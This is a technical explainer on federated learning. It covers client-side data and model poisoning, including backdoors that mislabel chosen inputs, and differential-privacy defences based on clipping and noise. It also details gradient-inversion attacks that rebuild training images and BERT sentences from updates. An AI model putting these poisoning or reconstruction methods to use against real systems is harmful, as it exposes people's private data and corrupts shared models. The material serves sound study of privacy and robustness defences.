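# Gradient noise as a defence against both data poisoning and the reconstruction of training data

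## Federated learning and its two threats

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves the people or organisations who hold it. Each holder, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the method at Google, with phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). The text people type and the photos they take are useful for training keyboard and photo apps, but this data is private and there is a lot of it. Researchers call training across phones cross-device, and training across a handful of clients such as hospitals or banks cross-silo. One phone among hundreds of millions may take part in one round of training or none, while a hospital takes part in nearly every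 round.

In federated learning, each client keeps its data and sends the server an update computed from it. These updates create two threats. A dishonest client can send an update that corrupts the shared model (poisoning), and anyone who reads an honest client's update may be able to rebuild the training examples used to compute it (reconstruction).

### One round of training

At the start of round $t$ the server picks some clients at random and sends them the model's current weights $w_t$. Suppose client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, and the clients in the round hold $n$ between them. Write $F_k(w)$ for the average loss on client $k$'s examples, the loss being a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The client computes the gradient $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$. This is a vector with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that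 weight rises. The client sends $g_k$ to the server, which averages the gradients, counting larger datasets for more, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. McMahan and colleagues call this scheme FedSGD. The weighted average of the clients' gradients equals the gradient of the loss on their pooled data, so the server takes the same step it would take if it held all the data itself.

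The clients could just as well take the step themselves. Each would compute $w^k_{t+1} = w_t - \eta g_k$ and send back the new weights, and the server would average those. The result is identical. But once the procedure has this form, nothing obliges a client to stop after one step, and this is the idea behind federated averaging, or FedAvg. The client splits its data into small batches $b$ of $B$ examples and repeats

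$$w^k \leftarrow w^k - \eta \nabla \ell(w^k; b)$$

for $E$ passes over its data, or about $E n_k / B$ steps in all, where $\ell(w^k; b)$ is the loss on one batch. The server then averages the clients' weights. If $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$ is the change that client $k$ made, the server's rule is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

With the extra local work, McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than with FedSGD-style training. Averaging separately trained networks does not always work. When they trained two digit recognisers from different random starting weights and averaged them, the result was a bad model. When both started from the same weights, as FedAvg's clients do in every round, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone.

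An update is either a gradient $g_k$ or a change in weights $\Delta_k$. After a single step on the client's full dataset, $\Delta_k = -\eta g_k$, so anyone who knows the learning rate $\eta$ can compute one from the other. After many steps, $\Delta_k$ is a sum of gradients that the client computed at different weights, and is harder to trace back to any one example.

### Poisoning

The server cannot check an update by repeating the calculation, because it does not have the data. It also averages the updates, and Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* that one compromised participant can move the mean anywhere. For example, with ten clients of equal size, a client that wants the average to equal some vector $u$ sends $10u$ minus the sum of the other nine updates. It needs to know or guess those nine, but if they are small, sending $10u$ will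 bring the average close to $u$.

Poisoning can be untargeted or targeted. Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model useless by ruining its accuracy or preventing training from converging. Targeted poisoning leaves the model accurate on nearly everything but makes it fail on inputs the attacker chooses. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey, calls any such targeted failure a "backdoor" and gives the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. The attacker may make the error appear only when the picture contains a small visual mark, or make it appear with every green car, so that nobody has to alter the picture after training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "backdoor" only for the version with a mark.

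Backdoors are harder to defend against than untargeted attacks. Untargeted attacks usually need a large share of the clients, according to NIST, and the drop in accuracy makes them easy to detect, whereas a backdoor barely changes overall accuracy. The two categories can overlap, since an attack on a feature present in every test image is an untargeted attack even if the attacker intended a backdoor.

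There are also two ways to carry out a poisoning attack. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples, for instance by swapping labels, and the client's software then trains on them as normal. In model poisoning, also called model update poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly. Model poisoning can do everything data poisoning can, because an attacker who controls the update can privately train on any false dataset and send the vector that results. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) rightly calls this reduction trivial.

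Poisoned data cannot reproduce every attack that sends gradients directly. If the model has $d$ weights, a direct attacker can send any vector in a $d$-dimensional space, but data can produce only some of those vectors. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) quantify this limit in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values to adjust, while even the small convolutional network that McMahan and colleagues trained on handwritten digits has 1,663,370 weights.

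The practical importance of this gap is less clear than the count suggests. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) conjectured that direct change is provably stronger but reported no known proof. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) then proved something close to the opposite for one class of systems. In that setting, each user keeps a personal model, and a penalty ties it to the shared one. The loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), and any user who supplies enough consistent data is sure to get back the personal model that the data describes. Under those conditions, if a stream of false gradients that settles to a limit can steer the shared model to some target, then a false dataset exists that brings it as close to the target as the attacker likes. The attacker works out which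 personal model would pull the shared model to the target, invents a large number of inputs, and labels them as that personal model would.

For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, the evidence is mixed. Poisoned data can sometimes do as much damage as malicious gradients sent directly, but much less reliably. Bouaziz and colleagues took malicious gradients and searched for images that would produce nearly the same ones, much as a reconstruction attack does. Their attacker sees the current weights, holds some similar data and can make new images at every step. Against plain averaging, direct attacks reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10%, the level of guessing, with as little as 1% of the contributions malicious. Poisoned images at the same 1% had this effect in three runs out of four, but only with one of the three attacks they tried and only under ordinary gradient descent.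 Under Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, the images only slowed training, and the best accuracy fell from 67% to between 61% and 63% with a fifth of each batch poisoned.

A rule that limits what any update can do to the model also limits what poisoned data can do, but checking the data doesn't stop a client that ignores its data when it sends an update. Poisoned data still deserves separate attention because more people can feed false data to an app than can rewrite its software. As Farhadkhani and colleagues note, a user who has fed in false data can hand over the whole dataset and prove that every calculation on it was correct. Such a user also leaves any safeguards in the client's software in place, whereas an attacker who rewrites the software can remove them.

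### Reconstruction

A reconstruction attack, also called gradient inversion or gradient leakage, recovers training examples, such as a photograph or a typed sentence, from an update. It reveals more than membership inference, which only establishes whether a known example was in the training set. McMahan and colleagues recognised the risk from the start. An update cannot contain more information than the data it came from, and they expected it to contain much less, but they gave an example where it still reveals a lot. If a language model's inputs simply record which words occur in a text, the gradient is non-zero exactly at the words the user has typed, so the server can read them off. They expected dense networks to be harder to attack, but not safe. Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024) report in *Dealing Doubt*, a survey of these attacks, that researchers generally count an attack as successful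 if it recovers at least one image from a batch. NIST uses "data reconstruction" for a related attack that starts from the finished model instead of an update.

### Who sees what

Both threats depend on the attacker's position in the system. The table lists five positions, based on *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Shi and colleagues, and *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026).

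| Adversary | What it sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | The model and every client's update, in all rounds | Nothing: it follows the protocol and studies what arrives |
| Malicious server | The same | The model it sends out, which may differ from client to client; the way it combines updates |
| Malicious client | Its own data, and the shared model in the rounds it joins | Its data, its local training and its update |
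| Malicious clients colluding with the server | Everything the server sees, plus those clients' own data and updates | Everything that the server and those clients can change |
| Outsider with the final model | The finished weights, or only the model's answers to queries | Nothing in training |

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, not individual updates. Colluding clients weaken this protection because the server can subtract their known updates from the sum. If all but one of the clients in a round collude with the server, this subtraction reveals the remaining client's update.

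Shi and colleagues found that a curious server can rebuild single images accurately but does worse as batches and images grow, while a malicious one can alter the model it sends so that individual examples stand out in the update a client returns. A malicious server can also spoil the model at any time, since it does the averaging, so poisoning is mostly a concern with clients. A client does not receive other clients' updates, but it can compare the shared model before and after a round to get the combined update of everyone who took part. If only two clients took part, each can work out the other's update.

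### Differential privacy

Some measure is necessary of how much an output reveals about the data behind it, and the standard one is differential privacy (DP). Take a randomised method $A$, such as a training procedure that adds noise, and two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit of data. The method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

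$$P(A(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(A(D') \in S) + \delta$$

Suppose that without a certain person's data the output would fall in $S$ with probability 1%. With $\varepsilon = 1$, adding that person's data can raise this probability to at most 2.7% plus $\delta$, a small allowance for exceptions. An observer therefore learns little from the output about whether the data was included. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is almost 3,000, so the bound exceeds 100% and doesn't limit the probability of this event. Smaller values of both parameters mean more privacy.

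The guarantee applies to a particular output and the people who see it. If the server collects updates without noise and adds noise only to their average, the published model may satisfy the inequality with a small $\varepsilon$, but the server has still seen each original update.

The guarantee also depends on the unit it protects. In record-level DP, the two datasets differ in one training example. A hospital that trains on 10,000 scans might use it so that no single scan has much influence on the output. In user-level DP, the datasets differ in everything that one client holds. A keyboard app would want this because a habit that runs through a user's thousands of messages would still be visible under a record-level guarantee. User-level DP is stronger. A record-level guarantee does extend to groups of records, but it weakens quickly as the group grows. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ per record,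 the factor for 20 records together is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

The definition of differential privacy (DP) applies whether or not a client is honest, so the same inequality that protects a private person's data also limits how far a malicious client's data can shift the distribution of trained models. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that a standard defence against malicious updates, capping the length of each one and adding random noise to their sum, is the same procedure as training with user-level DP. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, treat noise as a remedy for both threats and find that in each case it is difficult to add enough to stop the attack without ruining the model. NIST judges that clipping and DP only partly mitigate poisoning and usually reduce accuracy.

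Where the noise is added matters as well as how much. Noise hides a client's data from a curious server only if it is added before the server reads the update, but a malicious client cannot be trusted to add noise or to respect a cap on the size of its update. Since both threats depend on the update, the question is whether one change to it can reduce both, and who would have to make that change.

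## How clipping and noise are applied to gradients

Researchers first combined clipping and noise to protect data that one organisation holds in one place. The federated version follows the same steps but clips each client's whole update instead of each training example's gradient.

### DP-SGD: clipping each example's gradient

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a model on small random batches of examples. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave the version of it that is now standard for private training, DP-SGD. With $N$ examples in total, each step runs as follows:

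1. Pick each example independently with probability $q$, which gives $L = qN$ examples on average.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for every example picked.
3. Clip each gradient to length $C$: $\;\bar g_i = g_i \,/\, \max(1, \|g_i\|/C)$.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise to the sum: an independent, normally distributed random number for every weight, with mean 0 and standard deviation $zC$.
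5. Divide by $L$ and move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

Steps 3 to 5 use the noisy average

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{L}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal N(0,\, z^2C^2 I)\Big)$$

Here $\|g_i\|$ is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With $C = 1$, a gradient of length 50 shrinks to length 1 and keeps its direction, while a gradient of length 0.4 is unchanged. Adding or removing one example therefore changes the sum by a vector of length at most $C$. This maximum is called the sensitivity of the sum, and the noise is proportional to it. Ordinary training often clips gradients too, for stability, but it can clip after averaging. That would not be enough here, because one very large gradient could dominate the average before it was clipped.

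Abadi and colleagues add noise to the gradients during training because there is no useful bound on how far one example can shift the final weights of a neural network. Adding noise only to the finished model would be simpler, but they point out that noise sized for the worst case would make the model useless.

A smaller clipping bound $C$ distorts more gradients, but a larger one requires proportionally more noise for the same privacy. In *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism*, Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam (2026) have each client reset the bound for each layer in every round to the median length of its current gradients. They treat that median as given in their privacy guarantee, but the client computes it from private data without adding noise, so the size of the noise later added to the gradients can itself leak information. They tested the method only on a toy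 regression with labels $y = x_1 + x_2 + 1$.

### DP-FedAvg: clipping a client's whole update

DP-SGD gives record-level DP, but a keyboard model needs user-level DP. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, therefore moved the clipping up a level. In their method, DP-FedAvg, a client trains on its own data for as many steps as it likes, and only the total change in weights $\Delta_k$ has to fit within the bound. Everything the client holds then has a limited effect on the sum, and the result is user-level DP. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, write the server's step in one line:

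$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{clip}(\Delta_k, C) + \mathcal N(0,\, z^2C^2 I)\Big)$$

From here on, $n$ is the number of clients in a round, whereas in the formulas for plain federated averaging it counted training examples.

The method differs from plain FedAvg in two ways. The server divides the sum of client updates by the expected number of clients rather than the number that took part. Dividing by the actual number would roughly double the bound on one client's influence, because adding a client would change both the sum and the divisor. The method also caps each client's weight, so that a huge dataset cannot give a client unlimited influence.

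In the pseudocode of McMahan and colleagues, the client clips its own update before sending it, but in the version of Xie and colleagues, the server does the clipping. Either approach works for protecting the privacy of honest clients. Only clipping by the server protects against poisoning, because a malicious client can skip the step.

McMahan and colleagues tried DP-FedAvg on a next-word predictor with 1.35 million weights, using Reddit posts by 763,430 users. With about 100 users a round and $C = 20$, one user can move the average by up to 0.2. At $z = 1$, the noise on each weight must have a standard deviation of 0.2, which ruined the model. With 5,000 users a round and $C = 15$, the standard deviation falls to 0.003. Accuracy was then 17.49%, against 17.62% without clipping or noise, with a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 4.6$ at $\delta = 10^{-9}$. This required about 60 times as much computation.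 The 17.49% is an estimate because they trained with only 100 users a round at the lower noise, after two runs with 100 and 1,250 users had given almost identical accuracy curves.

### How privacy loss adds up

Every round gives an observer another noisy view of the clients' data, and an observer with many of these can average the noise away. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, calls composition the most important property of DP. Composition means that several private analyses of the same people's data are still private when taken together. The guarantee weakens with each analysis, and privacy accounting tracks how much.

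The quantity to track is the privacy loss of an output $o$,

$$c(o) = \ln \frac{P(A(D) = o)}{P(A(D') = o)}$$

where $D$ contains the client's data and $D'$ does not. A loss of 0 means that the output was equally likely either way. Roughly speaking, a method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private if the loss exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. Suppose a client sends an update of full length $C$ in a round, and an observer sees the noisy sum. The loss is then itself a normally distributed random number, with mean $1/(2z^2)$ and standard deviation $1/z$. Losses from independent rounds add up, so after $T$ rounds the mean is $T/(2z^2)$ and the standard deviation $\sqrt{T}/z$. A conversion formula in Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, turns this into

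$$\varepsilon \le \frac{T}{2z^2} + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\;\frac{\sqrt{T}}{z}$$

With $z = 1$ and $\delta = 2.5 \times 10^{-7}$, $\varepsilon \le 6.0$ for a client that takes part in one round and $\varepsilon \le 674$ for one that takes part in 1,000 rounds. The second bound is too weak to guarantee meaningful privacy.

Sampling is what rescues the guarantee. If the server draws each of a million clients with probability 1/1,000 in every round, a client takes part about once in 1,000 rounds, and an observer of the model doesn't know when. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, state the principle: a private method run on a random subsample gives stronger privacy than the same method run on everyone. McMahan and colleagues calculated the effect for exactly these numbers, with the same $z$ and $\delta$:

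| Clients per round, out of 1 million | $z$ | $\varepsilon$ after 1 round | after 1,000 rounds | after 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 8.13 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.73 | 3.06 | 187 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 1.95 |

These are upper bounds from the moments accountant, a method devised by Abadi and colleagues. For a range of values $\lambda$, it computes $\alpha(\lambda) = \ln \mathbb E\,[e^{\lambda c}]$, which describes the whole distribution of the privacy loss $c$. It adds these values over the rounds, then converts the total into a privacy guarantee through $\delta = \min_\lambda e^{\alpha(\lambda) - \lambda\varepsilon}$. The resulting $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $q\sqrt{T}$. In an example with $q = 0.01$, $z = 4$ and 10,000 steps, the moments accountant gives $\varepsilon = 1.26$. The best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same training run, because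 its bound was looser.

Sampling improves privacy only against those who don't know which clients were picked, so it doesn't protect clients from the server that picks them. Random sampling is also hard to carry out with phones, which take part only when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021) presents DP-FTRL, which correlates the noise between rounds and needs no random sampling. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, production systems for phone keyboards use this method. These systems also make a client wait a minimum number of rounds before it takes part again.

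### Weak DP

A defence against poisoning can use clipping and noise without any privacy accounting. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) clipped updates and added enough noise to limit backdoors, choosing the amount by experiment. Privacy was not their aim, and they called the method "weak" differential privacy.

With 30 clients a round and $C = 5$, they used a noise level of 0.025 per weight. They call this number the variance in the text and the standard deviation in the plots. If it is the standard deviation of the noise on the average, then $z = 0.025 / (5/30) = 0.15$, and a single round has an $\varepsilon$ of about 54 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. If it is the variance, $z$ is about 0.95, a single round has an $\varepsilon$ of about 5.6, and the guarantee weakens with each further round. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central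 Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, object that this approach ignores earlier rounds, which makes the total $\varepsilon$ very large. Weak DP still satisfies the definition of DP for some finite $\varepsilon$, so there is no sharp boundary between the two. In practice, the term means that the noise was not chosen to reach a useful $\varepsilon$.

### Who adds the noise

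In DP-FedAvg, the server adds noise once, to the combined update. This central noise protects clients from people who see the resulting model, but it does not hide a client's update from the server. Clipping hardly helps, because it changes only the update's length, not its direction. Clients must therefore trust the server to keep their updates private and to add the noise correctly, as Naseri and colleagues note.

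With local noise, each client adds the full amount of noise before it sends anything, so it doesn't have to trust anyone else. The noise can protect either a whole client or a single record. Naseri and colleagues protect records by having each client run DP-SGD on its own data. Noise that protects a whole client has to hide everything about that client in a single message, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* judges this impractical for phones because the resulting models perform too poorly. Local noise may suit hospitals or companies that each hold data on many people, if the aim is to protect each person.

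Distributed noise is meant to match the accuracy of central noise without a trusted server. Each client adds a small share of noise with standard deviation $zC/\sqrt{n}$. The variances of independent shares add, so the sum of $n$ shares has standard deviation $zC$, as if the server had added the noise. A single share is too weak to protect its client, so the clients also need secure aggregation to mask each update together with its noise share. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* cautions that the guarantee then rests on stronger assumptions than local DP does. One of them is that enough clients add their shares. If a tenth of them drop out or cheat, the standard deviation of the total noise falls to $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 95%, of what it should be. Kairouz and colleagues allow for this gradual loss in their analysis.

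| Placement | Who sees clean updates | Whom a client must trust | Can a malicious client skip the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The server | The server, to keep updates private and to add the noise | Not the noise, and not the clipping if the server does it |
| Local | Nobody but the client itself | Nobody else | Yes, both clipping and noise |
| Distributed | Nobody, while secure aggregation holds | The cryptographic protocol, and enough other clients to add their shares | Yes, its noise share, and the clipping too unless the protocol checks it |

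Having clients clip and add noise to their own gradients best protects honest clients from the server, but it also relies most on dishonest clients to apply these steps. Naseri and colleagues found that backdoors can become more accurate when only the honest clients add local noise.

Trusted hardware could ease this conflict. *How to DP-fy Your Data* describes servers with a sealed processing area whose published code outsiders can verify. Phones encrypt their data so that only this area can read it, and the operator sees only the noisy result. Google has used such a system to find new words typed on its keyboard, but the approach has so far been used mainly to gather statistics rather than to train models.

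### A running example

Later sections all use $n = 1{,}000$ clients per round, a model with $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ weights, a clipping bound $C = 1$ and a noise multiplier $z = 1$.

The full amount of noise is a vector with a million independent entries, each with standard deviation $zC = 1$. Its squared length is the sum of a million squares that average 1, so its length is about

$$\sqrt{d}\; zC = \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} \times 1 = 1{,}000$$

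The noise vector has so many entries that their chance variations nearly cancel, and its length rarely differs from 1,000 by more than 2 or 3. A client that adds local noise therefore sends an update of length at most 1 plus noise of length about 1,000.

Averaging shrinks the noise by an amount that depends on its placement. A sum of 1,000 local noise vectors has a length of about $\sqrt{1{,}000} \times 1{,}000 \approx 31{,}600$, since variances add up and lengths grow only with their square root. Central noise enters the sum once, with length 1,000. Dividing both by the number of clients gives

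$$\text{local: } \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{d}\;zC}{n} \approx 32 \qquad\qquad \text{central: } \frac{\sqrt{d}\;zC}{n} = 1$$

The average of the clipped updates has length at most 1, so central noise is about as long as the strongest possible signal, and local noise is 32 times longer. Reducing local noise to length 1 would take $1{,}000^2$, or a million, clients in the round. *How to DP-fy Your Data* gives the general rule that local noise needs about $n^2$ clients to reach a signal-to-noise ratio similar to that of central noise with $n$ clients.

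Besides its total length, the noise can also be measured along a single direction, by taking its component along a fixed vector of length 1. This component has the same standard deviation as a single entry of the noise vector, however many weights the model has.

| | Noise on one update: total length | Noise on one update: along one direction | Noise in the average: total length | Noise in the average: along one direction |
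|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Local | 1,000 | 1 | 32 | 0.032 |
| Distributed | 32 | 0.032 | 1 | 0.001 |

Training can still work when the noise vector is as long as the signal, because the noise is spread over a million directions. If all 1,000 clients push the model the same way with updates of length 1, the average moves by 1 in that direction, while the typical noise in that direction is 0.001 with central placement or 0.032 with local placement. A single client moves the average by at most 0.001, which is no more than the typical noise in that direction with central placement.

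How much an observer can learn from one update with local noise depends on whether they already have a guess at the update. An observer with a guess of length 1 can measure how far the noisy vector extends along it and ignore all other directions. The result is 1 if the client sent that update and 0 if it sent nothing, plus a random error with a standard deviation of about 1. If the observer decides that the client sent the update whenever the result is above 0.5, they are right 69% of the time. Differential privacy has to protect against even this observer, which is why the formula for $\varepsilon$ does not include the number of weights. An observer who has no guess and wants to reconstruct the client's data from the update has to deal with the noise in all million directions.

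## How training examples are recovered from gradients, and how noise prevents it

A gradient often contains enough information to recover the training example that produced it. An attacker can calculate the example directly for some networks, but for others has to search for an input that would have produced the same gradient. Adding noise to the gradient disrupts both the calculation and the search.

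### Exact recovery from a linear layer

In a linear layer, also called a fully connected layer, every input value feeds every output. The layer multiplies its input $x$ by weights $W$ and adds biases $b$, so output $i$ is $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j + b_i$. Let $s_i = \partial \ell/\partial y_i$ be the rate at which the loss $\ell$ changes with that output. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i} = s_i \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} = s_i\,x_j$$

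Each weight gradient is the bias gradient times an input value, so dividing it by the bias gradient gives that input value. Suppose an output has a bias gradient of 0.2 and weight gradients of (0.1, 0.06). Then the input was (0.1/0.2, 0.06/0.2) = (0.5, 0.3). The attacker doesn't need to know the weights or the label.

*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proved that the method also works through a stack of linear layers, provided that the loss responds to at least one output of each layer. The attacker recovers the input of the last layer, then works backwards. Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the picture, and have a linear layer only at the end. In these classifiers, division recovers the input of the linear layer, which is an internal summary of the picture.

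Noise makes the division unreliable. Suppose the client adds 0.02 to the bias gradient and $-0.01$ and $0.01$ to the weight gradients. The attacker now calculates 0.09/0.22 ≈ 0.41 and 0.07/0.22 ≈ 0.32, with errors of 0.09 and 0.02. If the noise on the bias gradient had been $-0.19$, the first result would have been 0.09/0.01 = 9. Small noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every entry causes an error in $x_j$ with standard deviation of about $\sigma\sqrt{1+x_j^2}\,/\,|s_i|$. For $x_j = 0.5$, $|s_i| = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, that is 0.056.

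Averaging gradients over a batch also makes examples harder to recover. If a second example has input (0.1, 0.9) and the same $s_i$, the division returns (0.3, 0.6), the average of the two inputs. But if only one example in the batch contributes to an output's gradients, the division still recovers that example exactly.

### Gradient matching in deep networks

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced a search that doesn't depend on a linear layer. The attacker knows the current weights and has seen the client's gradient $g$, and proceeds as follows:

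1. Start with a random picture $x'$ and a random label $y'$.
2. Compute the gradient $g'$ that this pair would produce.
3. Measure the squared distance $\|g' - g\|^2$.
4. Adjust $x'$ and $y'$ to reduce the distance, and repeat from step 2.

The attack reverses ordinary training by keeping the weights fixed and changing the picture. On small pictures of digits, objects and faces, the results were almost identical to the originals. Zhu and colleagues also attacked BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They searched over the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, then looked up the nearest real word for each. Within 30 iterations, they recovered three sentences from a conference website nearly word for word.

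The method had practical limits. Step 4 differentiates a gradient, so it needs a smooth activation function. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced the network's usual one, which has a kink at zero. They also used untrained weights throughout.

The attacker can often skip the search for the label. For a single example and the usual classification loss, $s_i$ in the last layer equals the probability that the model assigns to class $i$, minus 1 if $i$ is the correct class. Only the correct class has a negative $s_i$, so *iDLG* (2020) reads the label from the signs of the last layer's gradients before searching for the input.

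Geiping and colleagues made the search work on realistic networks by matching the gradient's direction and ignoring its length. They argued that the length mostly reflects how far training has progressed, while the direction carries information about the picture. Their attacker minimises

$$1 - \frac{\langle g', g\rangle}{\|g'\|\,\|g\|} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x')$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way. $\mathrm{TV}$ measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and penalising it favours smooth images over noisy ones.

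They compared the two approaches on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures using peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures picture quality in decibels. At 20 decibels the typical pixel error is 10% of the full brightness range, and at 10 decibels it is 32%.

| Average PSNR | Small network, untrained | Small network, trained | ResNet, untrained | ResNet, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by distance | 46.3 | 13.2 | 10.3 | 6.9 |
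| Matching by direction | 18.0 | 18.1 | 19.8 | 14.0 |

ResNet is a common deep design for image recognition. Distance matching was nearly perfect in the setting where Zhu and colleagues had tested it, but it failed on the trained ResNet. Direction matching still produced recognisable pictures from that network. Geiping and colleagues also recovered some full-size photographs from a trained network with 152 layers. Results varied with the picture, and the gradients revealed much of two photographs of fish but almost nothing of one of a black swan.

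### Batch size, local steps and training stage

Larger batches make matching harder because the attacker has to separate the contributions of many pictures to one vector. Zhu and colleagues' search handled at most eight pictures. Geiping and colleagues averaged the gradients of 100 pictures and could still recognise several in the reconstructions, so a large batch protects most of its pictures but not all.

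Pictures are especially hard to reconstruct when many in the batch share a label. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) found that the gradient of one picture aligns more closely with that of its batch as the number of pictures with the same label rises. If each of these pictures has a gradient that points in nearly the same direction as the batch's, matching that direction does little to tell them apart.

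Some early successes also relied on information that a server wouldn't normally have. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that Geiping and colleagues' attack used the private labels and the batch normalisation statistics. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network by their mean and variance over the current batch, and clients don't have to share that mean and variance. Without them, the attack lost detail on a batch of 16 small pictures and produced nothing recognisable from a single full-size photograph. The attacker can infer labels from the gradient, but not how many pictures share each one.

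*Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on federated averaging, where each client takes several local training steps before sending its update. Local steps were long thought to offer better protection, because the server never receives the intermediate weights at which the client computed its gradients. The attacker simulates the client's whole training run on invented pictures, then adjusts the pictures until the simulated update matches the real one. Every picture appears once in each pass over the data, so the attack also penalises differences between the average pictures of different passes.

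The experiments used small untrained networks and clients with 50 pictures each. The pictures came from FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, and CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The attacker knew the batch size, the number of passes over the data and how many pictures had each label.

| Passes over the data | Batch size | Local steps | FEMNIST recovered | CIFAR-100 recovered |
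|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 42.3% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 63.1% | 55.2% |
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 65.5% | 58.8% |
| 10 | 1 | 500 | 49.5% | 12.2% |

More passes over the data helped the attacker, probably because the client used each picture several times. An attack that treated the update as a single gradient recovered only 8.3% of the FEMNIST pictures after 100 steps. The full attack still recovered 48.5% when the attacker also had to estimate the label counts.

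Training weakens the attack because an example's gradient shrinks towards zero as the model learns to fit it. Matching the gradient's direction can still work when the gradient is small, but in the trained networks of Geiping and colleagues it lost fine detail and the positions of objects. The recovered pictures looked more like typical members of their class.

### Why clipping alone does little

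Clipping multiplies every entry of an update by the same number. If it halves the gradients in the linear-layer example, the attacker divides 0.05 and 0.03 by 0.1 and still gets (0.5, 0.3). Clipping also doesn't affect an attack that matches gradient direction, because scaling doesn't change cosine similarity.

*Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested this on small pictures of celebrities' faces. Direction matching reached a PSNR of 12.7 against clipping with a bound of 4, but only 3.1 against Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Distance matching reached only 6.8 against clipping, but an attacker can correct for this by clipping the simulated gradients to the length of the observed ones.

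Clipping is still necessary for a guarantee, because without it no fixed amount of noise would hide every update.

### How much noise an attacker faces

In the running example, a client that adds local noise sends an update of length at most 1 with noise of length about 1,000. An attacker who knows that the update came from a picture can ignore most of this noise. A 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 values, so small changes to it can move the gradient in at most 3,072 independent directions. Noise in the other 997,000 or so directions doesn't correspond to any change in the picture. The remaining noise has a length of about $\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 55$, which is still 55 times the maximum length of the update.

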